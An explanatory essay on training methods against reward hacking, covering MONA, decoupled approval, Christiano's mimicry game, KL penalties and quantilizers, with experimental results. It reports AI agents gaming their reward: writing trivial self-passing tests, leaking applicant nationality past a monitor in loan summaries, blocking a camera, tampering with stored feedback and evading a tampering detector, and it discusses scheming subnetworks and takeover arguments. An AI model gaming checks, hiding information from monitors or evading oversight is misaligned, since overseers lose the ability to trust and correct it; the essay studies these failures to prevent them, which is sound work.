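In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of these tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

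Ordinary training produced higher scores but worse programs. After about 500 training steps, the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. This scored slightly higher than sorting, because calling the sorting function would have added eight characters and lowered the score by 0.016 points. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests the researchers had held back.

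The MONA agent avoided trivial tests even though they were correct and the rater had to judge correctness. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, said that the rater probably also favoured more comprehensive tests a little. He conceded that if it had rated correctness alone, trivial tests would have received about the same reward as good ones, and the result would have depended on what the model already tended to write. The rater's preference for better tests was not enough by itself, since the same rater failed to stop the hack under ordinary training. MONA removed the pressure toward trivial tests, so even a weak preference could then lead the agent to write better ones.

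In the second environment, the agent had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

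The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, although the monitor almost never objected to its summaries. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not, which showed that the ordinary agent's summaries had leaked information about nationality.

The monitor does not seem to have caused this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality and leaked it anyway. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A firm could therefore get hidden reasoning even if it never trained its agent against a monitor.

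The third environment was a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the designers expected one delivery. But an agent that first pushed a box in front of the camera could deliver both. Delivering both earned at least 1.5 points, while a single delivery earned less than 1, so an agent that planned far enough ahead would always prefer to block the camera.

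Here the researchers could vary the agent's *optimization horizon*, the number of steps ahead it planned. They calculated the approval from a policy that did the job properly, and added random noise to imitate a less perceptive overseer. With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered one box as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the one-step agent failed more often, but even with a lot of noise, an agent with some longer horizon did well without hacking. Longer horizons also remained safe when blocking the camera took two or three boxes. A designer who doesn't know what the hack will be cannot tell where the safe range ends, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend estimating it conservatively.

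Another experiment started an agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This shows that MONA can remove a hack the agent already uses, which matters because an agent can also avoid a hack in training simply by never trying it.

The results in these environments are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive, because the two methods differed in little else. They are weaker evidence about large systems, because the researchers designed each environment to contain a hack that earned more reward. In another environment, where two agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training never produced the stable collusion the researchers expected, so they could not tell whether MONA would have prevented it.

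### When a frozen policy finishes the task

In the main loan experiment, a language model judged each summary. Farquhar and colleagues then tried a source of approval that looks more objective. A *frozen* policy, one that no longer learns, made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the score of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still learned from one step at a time and got no credit for its own later decisions.

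The segment test would work the same way if the overseer measured what the baseline went on to achieve instead of predicting it. Freezing the policy also seems a sensible precaution. In ordinary training, the same agent writes and reads the summary, so the two steps can adapt to each other and develop a private code for passing information, which a frozen policy cannot learn to read.

The reward hacking still returned quickly. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities, the loan decisions again depended on nationality, which they had not done when a language model rated the summaries. This could happen without the frozen policy learning anything, because it already reacted to summaries in regular ways. The agent learned which summaries led the policy to the rewarded answer, and those summaries again carried information about nationality.

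A separate analysis suggests that ordinary training began with much the same trick. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agents' summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, had it make the decisions, and compared its scores with the agents' own. The frozen copy earned only about half as much as the MONA agent, whose summaries were neutral and whose skill lay in the decision. Early in ordinary training the gap was much smaller, so the agent's success owed little to its own decisions. The gap grew later because the ordinary agent had found a version of the leak that it could read better than the frozen copy could.

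This is a serious problem for any scheme that scores an action by a baseline's measured results. Let $V^b(s)$ be the true value under the baseline, in terms of what people want, and let $\hat V^b(s)$ be the total that the overseer measures when the baseline finishes the task. If the segment itself earns no reward, its measured advantage is

$$\hat V^b(s_{k+1})-\hat V^b(s_k)=\underbrace{V^b(s_{k+1})-V^b(s_k)}_{\text{real improvement}}+\underbrace{e(s_{k+1})-e(s_k)}_{\text{change in error}},\qquad e=\hat V^b-V^b.$$

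Training rewards the agent equally for an advantage gained through honest information and one gained by leaking nationality. On the loan task, a frozen decision maker could average at most 0.4 with an honest summary and would average 1 with perfect information about nationality. A leak could therefore add up to 0.6 to a summary's measured advantage, even though the task's designers did not want nationality to affect the decision.

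The overseer also can't prevent this just by protecting the measuring instrument. In the loan task, the agent changed the score by changing what the frozen policy did, without tampering with how decisions were scored. On the building site, the agent might leave the human manager a handover file with an inspection schedule that skips the floor. An honest manager who followed the schedule would send the client a clean record, get a good rating, and unknowingly complete the hack. The segment guarantee still holds for these ratings, but it ensures only that the client will be as happy as they would be with the manager, whatever has happened to the floor.

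The damage depends on how far the measured result can differ from what people want. When a reference model finishes a mathematics problem and a computer checks the answer exactly, any step that leads the model to the right answer has helped, however it did so. The loan task is at the other extreme, because Farquhar and colleagues designed it so that the unwanted information would improve the measured result. It shows that freezing the baseline is no safeguard, but it doesn't show how often an agent would find a similar strategy in ordinary work.

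Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of producing approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can earn it |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps they understand and could build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Steps they understand, even if they could not finish the plan |
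| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Anything the predictor expects to score well, including a hack it has noticed |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and measures the result | Also hacks that the overseer completes unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and judges the result | Most of what ordinary training rewards, if it works in the simulator |
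| Lets the agent finish for real and uses the final reward | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The segment test belongs in the first row if the overseer predicts what the baseline could do next, and in the fourth if the overseer runs the baseline to measure this. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out. The order of the rows is their judgement, and their experiments test only parts of it.

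### Judging an action the agent may not take

Even approval for a single step can go wrong if the step changes how the overseer's answer reaches the agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the agent sample two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out the first, asks the overseer about the second, and learns only from the answer.

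Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper with the scoreboard, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score appears next. If the overseer always judges the action taken, working shows a score of 1 and tampering shows 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent draws the two actions separately, the extra 10 points are as likely to land on a question about working as on one about tampering:

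| How often the agent tampers | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 |

Working leads by 1 in both rows, which is the true difference, so training moves the agent toward working. In general, if $k$ is the action the overseer judges, $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval and $c$ is the *corruption*, the amount that tampering adds, the average training update is

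$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The symbol $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make $k$ more likely. The corruption doesn't depend on $k$, so it factors out. Its term then vanishes because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, which makes the average of that direction zero.

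Uesato and colleagues tested this in *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. In the main task, the agent had to collect small apples and then unlock a door to reach a large one. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
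|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on rewards the agent cannot disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from looking only one step ahead. The agents with one-step approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not seek them out. Decoupling brought the tampering rate down to 6%, the same as for an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks. In a second pair of agents, which used a different learning algorithm, the rate went from 26% to 12%. The tampering detector had worked well on agents trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to evade it.

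The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the results provide little evidence about human overseers who make mistakes. *REALab* also acknowledges that its blocks play a smaller part in the tasks than human contact would in the real world, which makes tampering less likely in the experiments.

The proof assumes that tampering affects the scores of all actions equally, but persuasion usually doesn't. An agent that talks the client into written reports raises the client's opinion of written reports in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. If tampering adds its 10 points only when the overseer is judging tampering, its average score is 10 times the chance that the agent tampers. This is below the score of 1 for working if the chance is under 10%, and above it if the chance is over 10%. Uesato and colleagues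 suspect this is why their method often works even when the assumption fails, but they have not proved it.

Decoupled approval is a version of the *approval-directed agents* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent chooses the action its overseer would rate most highly, and the overseer may judge an action other than the one the agent takes. MONA has a similar aim. The timing of the judgement matters because an agent that wants a good rating next month has a reason to get it by deceiving the overseer now. If the agent instead chooses plans by how the overseer would rate them today, a plan to deceive the overseer will normally get a low score.

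An agent that weighs ten options a second gets through 288,000 in an eight-hour day, far more than a person could judge, so a trained model would usually have to stand in for the overseer. Heath (2026) tried this in the grid with the camera in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval.

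| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published figures but are not a new replication. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The average return in that run suggests that the agent usually wandered until its 50 steps ran out. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. We don't yet know whether the agent would learn the task, the hack or both with longer training.

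### Misled approvers and lost moves

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and some appeared in the programming experiment. Even with good tests, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with the length penalty. They argue that an overseer can find and fix such a hack more easily when it fits within one step, partly because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to deceive. In the interview with Filan, Lindner added that over many steps an agent can drift into situations that people don't understand at all, where they are likely to trust the score over their own judgement.

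The argument depends on the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable damage. For the warehouse, a step might be one order of materials but not the whole foundation. They concede that a strongly superhuman agent might need very short steps, and that nobody knows how short.

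Filan put a more basic objection to Lindner, taken from a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who approves a step has to imagine what will follow, and may imagine it wrongly. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves it, expecting a bestseller, but the paragraph is the start of a piece of propaganda. Training that optimizes only one step ahead would then still reward the first step of a long harmful plan.

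Lindner's main defence is that the first steps of a hack tend to look odd. An overseer who cannot say what is wrong with a step may still see no reason to prefer it and score it slightly lower, which is enough for training to move away from it. This is plausible for hacks an agent finds by accident, but less reassuring when the agent has trained for a long time on the approval itself, because under the theorem it still has a reason to influence that score. Wen and colleagues found that small language models trained on human approval became better at getting wrong answers past human raters, and each answer was a single step.

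MONA also gives up strategies whose value people cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues write that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get Move 37 with MONA. In Go, that would be a pure loss. The method makes more sense when the outcome measure is poor and the potential harm from a surprising strategy would outweigh the potential benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first and patch what they found. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all, because training against a weak monitor leaves behind the behaviour it cannot detect.

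## Training an agent to be indistinguishable from a human doing the task

An agent trained on approval has an incentive to make every action look as good as possible. Training an agent only to imitate a particular person removes this incentive, because an action that looks better than the person's distinguishes the agent from the person just as surely as one that looks worse. The firm could also train its warehouse agent this way without scoring any finished warehouse.

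In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano discusses a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The idea is attractive because such a system "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes. He still considers it seriously flawed, because most realistic machines cannot copy a person exactly in any rich area of work, and the closest copy they can manage may be useless.

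### The robot that copies by failing

His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5% of the time. The robot can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or let the pile collapse exactly as the person does. The person never takes 10 seconds, so a slow success matches none of the person's attempts, while a failure matches 5% of them. A robot trained to be indistinguishable from the person would therefore do best by always failing.

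In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the human should adapt too, by doing the task in a way the AI can copy. He describes a game with three players: *Hugh*, a human overseer; *Arthur*, the AI in training; and *Eva*, an AI evaluator. Hugh always does the task, but tries to do it in a way that makes Eva think he is Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and tries only to look like Hugh. Eva sees what both of them produced and guesses which is which.

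If Eva guesses correctly, Eva gets 1 point and Arthur loses 1. If Eva is wrong, the payoffs are the other way round. When Eva is right with probability $q$, Arthur's average payoff is

$$(1-q) - q = 1-2q,$$

which is −1 if Eva is always right and 0 if Eva can do no better than a coin flip. For the blocks, if Eva guesses as well as anyone could, Arthur's average payoffs are:

| | Arthur lets the pile collapse | Arthur stacks slowly |
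|---|---|---|
| Hugh works normally | −0.95 | −1 |
| Hugh stacks slowly | −1 | 0 |

When Hugh works normally, Arthur does slightly better by failing, because Eva has to guess in the 5% of rounds when Hugh also fails. Once Hugh slows down, Arthur does best by stacking the blocks.

Christiano based the game on generative adversarial models, in which one network produces images, such as pictures of faces, and another tries to tell them from real photographs. Unlike the photographs, which are fixed, Hugh can change his behavior to make it easier to imitate.

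### Comparing decisions before anyone acts on them

Hugh only occasionally has to repeat Arthur's work. Most of the time, the system takes the action $x$ that Arthur chooses. Sometimes, either at random or because another AI suspects a mistake, it pauses before taking $x$ and calls in Hugh and Eva. Both study the situation without seeing $x$. Hugh can question Eva about how it will judge, and can use other AI assistants. He then produces his own action $x'$, which must be what he wants Arthur to do and likely to pass for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is Arthur's. Arthur chooses every action to maximize its expected payoff, assuming this comparison will take place.

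Checking only a sample of decisions makes the method affordable. Suppose the warehouse agent makes 288,000 decisions in a working day and the firm checks one in 1,000. That leaves 288 comparisons, and if each takes Hugh ten minutes, the firm needs six people doing his job.

### What both can do in the same way

Arthur can learn a task this way only if Hugh and Arthur can both do it in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. Such tasks form the *intersection* of their abilities, which can be much more limited than the abilities of either. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but no task that requires moving is in the intersection, because Eva can tell walking from crawling.

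Christiano argues that the game will teach Arthur any task within the intersection. Suppose the game has settled down, with no player able to improve, and Arthur still fails at the task:

1. Hugh always succeeds, and Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Hugh and Arthur apart.
2. Eva's rule for doing so divides all the ways of succeeding into a set $H$, which Eva attributes to Hugh, and a set $A$, which Eva attributes to Arthur.
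3. Arthur cannot find any way of succeeding in $H$, or it would use it and pass for Hugh.
4. Hugh cannot find any way of succeeding in $A$, or he would use it and pass for Arthur.

So training fails only if Eva can learn to sort behavior into two kinds, one that Hugh cannot produce and one that Arthur cannot. For example, she could tell them apart by whether they cross the room upright or on all fours, but not by how quickly they stack blocks, because Hugh can slow down.

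The argument assumes that the game converges, which Christiano does not prove. It also concerns what each player can *learn* to do, so Arthur may fail at something well within its abilities because it never came across that behavior in training. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. Christiano suggests letting Hugh learn by trial and error from detailed feedback, making Eva's workings transparent, or training Eva to explain its guesses.

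*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea on simulated robots. A teacher program with full information about its surroundings taught a student program that had less. The researchers penalized the teacher for going where the student could not predict its actions. In a maze where the student couldn't tell the path from lava, a teacher trained without the penalty took the path, and its student could not follow. The penalized teacher went around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

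The gains were less clear in harder tasks. Students that flew a drone from camera images succeeded 46% of the time with an adapted teacher and 38% with an unadapted one, but the 38% figure varied by about 11 points across only three training runs. Simpler copying methods succeeded 5% and 8% of the time, so most of the improvement over them came from other changes to the training. For a robot arm opening a drawer, adapting the teacher raised success from 61% to 88%, as the teacher learned to keep its arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle. These results support the idea of working in a way that is easy to copy, but the teacher was a program that had learned from a task reward, so they don't show that the game works without a score.

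### How good Eva has to be

The first step of Christiano's argument requires Eva to recognize success. If Hugh commissions a ground survey and Arthur submits an invented one that looks the same, Eva can only guess whether it is real, and Arthur gets the same payoff as for a real survey. This is the informed oversight problem again, and making Eva smarter would not necessarily solve it.

Eva can also be too good. Christiano notes that experience with generative adversarial models shows the need to keep the two networks roughly equal. If Eva wins every round, Arthur earns −1 for every attempt, whether it was nearly right or hopeless, and can't tell how to improve. If Eva is too weak, Arthur can earn 0 with bad work. The firm would have to keep improving Eva as Arthur improved, and Hugh would have to keep up with Eva's changing judgements.

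Rare mistakes are hard to train away even with a perfect Eva. Suppose Arthur does something unmistakably inhuman once in 10,000 decisions and otherwise copies Hugh perfectly. Eva is then right 50.005% of the time, and Arthur's average payoff is −0.0001, almost the best it can get. At 288,000 decisions a day, Arthur would do this about 29 times a day, but a random comparison would include it only about once every 35 days. Christiano proposes having Eva screen actions and reject any that Arthur probably produced. This would catch obviously inhuman actions but not ones that look normal.

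### Whether anything optimizes for consequences

Christiano claims that no process in the scheme, apart from Hugh's own decisions, ever optimizes for consequences in the world. He thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

For Arthur's training, the claim largely holds. Eva guesses before anyone takes the action, so what the action does on the building site can't affect Arthur's reward. As with MONA, this depends on judging each action only by its own round. If training also counted later rounds, Arthur might gain by persuading the firm to adopt standard order forms, which would make Hugh's future orders easier to copy.

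Arthur can still influence Eva through the action itself, since Eva has to read it. If certain wordings confuse Eva, training will favour them, regardless of how they affect the project.

Hugh chooses his actions for their consequences, and Arthur copies those actions. If Hugh bargains hard with a supplier to save money, Arthur will learn to bargain hard too. An agent can therefore act on plans that aim at results without being rewarded for those results. The structure of the game doesn't determine what kind of computation Arthur develops to copy Hugh, and that question is the subject of a longer dispute.

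### Whether a copy of a person is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and taking control and then letting everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation.

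Nobody has taken control of humanity, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody has had the ability. Human records provide little evidence of what a person would do if they were running as ten thousand fast copies. The observation that few people want humanity to die out has less of this weakness.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view, from writers including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Evan Hubinger and Christiano himself, who considers his own argument possible rather than likely. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes over its behaviour for other ends. Four can be put briefly:

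| Argument | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|
| Good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. The part that makes them has the goal of accuracy, and could serve it best by controlling humanity. | That part has only ever affected a computation. The simplest model of its actions stops there, so it would see no way to act on the outside world. |
| The imitator may come to believe that intelligent beings broadcast its data in order to slip in harmful "mistakes" later. | The same explanation without the beings is simpler and fits the data equally well. |
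| An imitator of human writing may treat its situation as a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. | Human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so a copy of one would produce only a story. |
| An imitator that simulates human planning contains a planner, which may plan to take control. | The planner only produces a plan, and nothing in the argument connects that plan to real actions. |

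The fifth concern comes from Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* An imitator of human decisions will probably learn something close to the planning process behind them, but not that exact process. A manager might plan only as far as the end of the project, while the imitator might learn to plan without any end date. Cohen and Hutter restate this as a claim that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that an imitator has to account for all of its data, and that no human has ever behaved like a planner who first takes over the world to ensure success.

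This is a good reply if training has finished and the data are varied. It is less convincing for an imitator partway through training, which may have learned to plan before learning how people limit their plans. Krueger was very uncertain about how much the problem matters, and noted that small copying errors may be harmless.

The sixth argument is that a part of the network with its own goal might imitate humans during training only to avoid being changed, then pursue that goal after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would come to believe in a world that lasts beyond the current training step. They also argue that its only useful function during training would be to let the imitating part work, which a fixed "yes" would do just as well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part. They acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network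 is built.

Imitators can still be harmful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists imitation learning and reinforcement learning as ways AI agents may become misaligned. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues) adds that a language model trained to predict human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Cohen is also a coauthor of that paper. The two positions are compatible, since a copy of a manager who hides mistakes to keep his job would also hide mistakes, but would not threaten humanity.

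While an imitator is still learning, one mistake can lead to completely different events, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator can ask the human for help, and does so less and less often as it learns. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, its probability under the imitator has an upper limit. This limit is useful for disasters that people rarely cause, but not for those they cause often.

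Cohen and Hutter's case also covers only pure imitators. They consider reinforcement learners that plan over the long term far more dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping such a learner close to a learned imitator can fail to make it safe.

### No better than the person

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the person it copies, though it may work faster and more consistently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise sees no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize beyond the ability of the people imitated. Christiano's game lowers the limit further, because Hugh has to give up anything that Arthur cannot copy. Arthur also couldn't make a habit of moves like Move 37, since Eva would quickly learn that Hugh almost never plays them.

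Christiano proposes getting past the limit by *bootstrapping*, in which each new AI learns to imitate a human who has help from earlier AIs. For example, a person might use an AI that performs basic movements to show another AI how to combine them. At the firm, Hugh could use the first Arthur to compare thousands of delivery schedules, and the second Arthur would learn to imitate the pair. If Hugh can do more with a good assistant than alone, each new Arthur learns to match a higher standard.

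Christiano is less sure that bootstrapping would work here than with approval-directed agents. One difficulty is that the trusted baseline changes every round. If Hugh accepts a flawed schedule from the first Arthur because he can't see the flaw, the second Arthur has to copy that mistake. If it avoided the mistake, Eva could more easily tell it apart from Hugh.

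## Keeping the agent statistically close to the baseline

An agent that only imitates the human manager can do little that the manager could not. To get more out of the agent, the firm could train it on the client's ratings after all, but limit how far its behaviour may move from the manager's. Cohen and colleagues sum up this idea as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do".

The limit applies to probabilities, so nobody has to understand the agent's plan or list the ways it could go wrong. If the manager would almost never hide a crack from the client, a policy close enough to the manager's will rarely do so either. The same goes for harmful acts that nobody has thought of. The amount of protection depends on how closeness is measured, and it differs greatly among the three measures below.

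### The KL penalty

The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For the agent's policy $\pi$ and the baseline $b$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\right].$$

For each action the agent takes, the fraction is how many times more likely the agent was to take it than the baseline. KL is the average of the logarithm of that number, measured in *nats* if the logarithm is natural. If the agent always takes an action that the baseline takes half the time, the KL is 0.69 nats. If the baseline takes that action once in 10,000 times, the KL is 9.2 nats.

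Developers of language models commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,b(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ is the model's response, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The baseline is often the same model before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate good responses. A response consists of many *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response, so training can charge the penalty token by token.

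The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; b(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. So if the baseline gives some response once in 22,000 times, and the reward model scores it one point above all the others, the trained model gives it about half the time. The penalty is the same whether the response is excellent or the reward model has overrated it.

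KL gives complete protection against anything the baseline would *never* do, because a policy that did it even occasionally would be infinitely far away. The protection is much weaker for things that are merely rare. If an event has probability $p$ under the baseline and $x$ under the agent, the distance between the two policies is at least

$$x\log\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p}.$$

If the baseline causes an event once in a million times, a limit of 1 nat lets the agent cause it about 9.5% of the time, and a limit of 13.8 nats lets the agent cause it every time. By the same calculation, a limit of 9.2 nats would let an agent play Move 37 with certainty. A KL limit therefore allows a few brilliant surprises, but also terrible ones that are just as unlikely under the baseline.

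The penalty has had mixed results. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that it significantly reduces reward hacking but restricts what the policy can learn and can make the final model worse. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a language model on the scores of a judge model and had a stronger judge grade the results. At all four penalty weights they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, the policies hacked the first judge in much the same way as they did with no penalty. The paper notes that this agrees with a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the penalty did not measurably improve results on the stronger measure.

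The penalty can also do harm when training would have improved on the baseline. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where training was making a model hack *less* than it had at the start. A strong penalty raised the hacking rate back to the baseline's and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some developers of recent models have left the penalty out.

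### Picking at random from the best options

Quantilizers limit rare harm more tightly. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduced her work with the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market. An agent that looks for the best way to do this might crash the market, because its goal doesn't penalize a crash.

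A quantilizer with fraction $q$ ranks the baseline's possible actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the baseline's total probability. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by how likely the baseline was to take it. With $q$ = 10%, for example, the firm could use a program that imitates the manager to draft 1,000 plans, score them all, and carry out a random one from the best 100.

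For each action, a quantilizer either drops it or divides its probability by $q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{b}[c].$$

If the manager's plans cause £500 of hidden damage on average, plans from the best tenth cause at most £5,000 on average. This holds even if the firm doesn't know what the damage is or which plans cause it. Likewise, an accident that the manager causes one time in a million can become at most ten times as likely. This quantilizer is 2.3 nats from the manager, but a *KL limit* of 2.3 nats would let the probability of that accident rise to about 20%. KL limits only an average, so an agent can behave normally most of the time and still make one kind of event far more likely.

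The bound on costs does not guarantee that the agent will do better than the manager. Suppose the manager's plans score 10 on average and the best tenth score 14, but the scores ignore a hidden cost. If the manager's hidden cost averages 0.1, the best tenth's averages at most 1, so their true value averages at least 14 − 1 = 13, compared with 9.9 for the manager. If the manager's hidden cost averages 1, the best tenth's could average 10, and the guarantee falls to 14 − 10 = 4, well below the manager's 9.

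A smaller $q$ gives higher scores but a weaker guarantee. A quantilizer would need a $q$ of about 1 in 10,000 to play Move 37 reliably, and the guarantee would then allow hidden costs up to 10,000 times the human player's.

### What happens when the agent chooses repeatedly

The factor of $1/q$ applies to a single choice. If the agent quantilizes at each of $T$ steps, every step can make a given sequence of actions $1/q$ times as likely, so the guarantee for the whole run is only

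$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost of the run}] \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}\mathbb{E}_b[\text{cost of the run}].$$

Suppose a hack requires 20 particular decisions in a row, and a manager would make each one half the time, independently of the others. Managers then complete the hack on about one in a million projects. A quantilizer with $q$ = 50% can make all 20 decisions every time, so it may complete the hack on every project without making any single decision that would be unusual for a manager.

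This can't happen if the harm from each step depends only on that step's action and earlier actions don't change later situations. The total harm is then at most $1/q$ times the baseline's, however many steps there are. Handling separate customer enquiries may come close to meeting these conditions, unlike a building project, where later stages depend on earlier ones.

The firm could keep the factor for the whole run at 100 by setting $q = 100^{-1/T}$. With 20 steps, $q$ is 0.79, so the agent can discard only the worst fifth of its options at each step. With 400 steps, it can discard only about the worst 1%, which leaves little room to improve on the manager. The firm could instead quantilize once over complete plans or, as a compromise, over short manoeuvres. Choosing among complete plans keeps the factor at $1/q$, but limits the agent to plans that a manager might have produced from beginning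 to end.

KL adds up over time in a similar way. A small distance of 0.05 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 400 tokens, which is enough for the model to always give a response that the baseline would give about once in 485 million samples.

### A limit on the states the agent visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the baseline to define reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the baseline encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline.

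One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. With human drivers, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But a self-driving car trained on average speed learned to stop on the slip road and block everyone behind it, so that traffic on the highway never had to slow down for merging cars. This raised the average speed but left the drivers on the slip road waiting indefinitely.

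This definition is narrower than the usual one. If the warehouse agent hid a cracked floor but did everything else so well that the client still ended up better off than with the manager, Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this as reward hacking. But the definition makes it possible to prove that a policy has avoided hacking.

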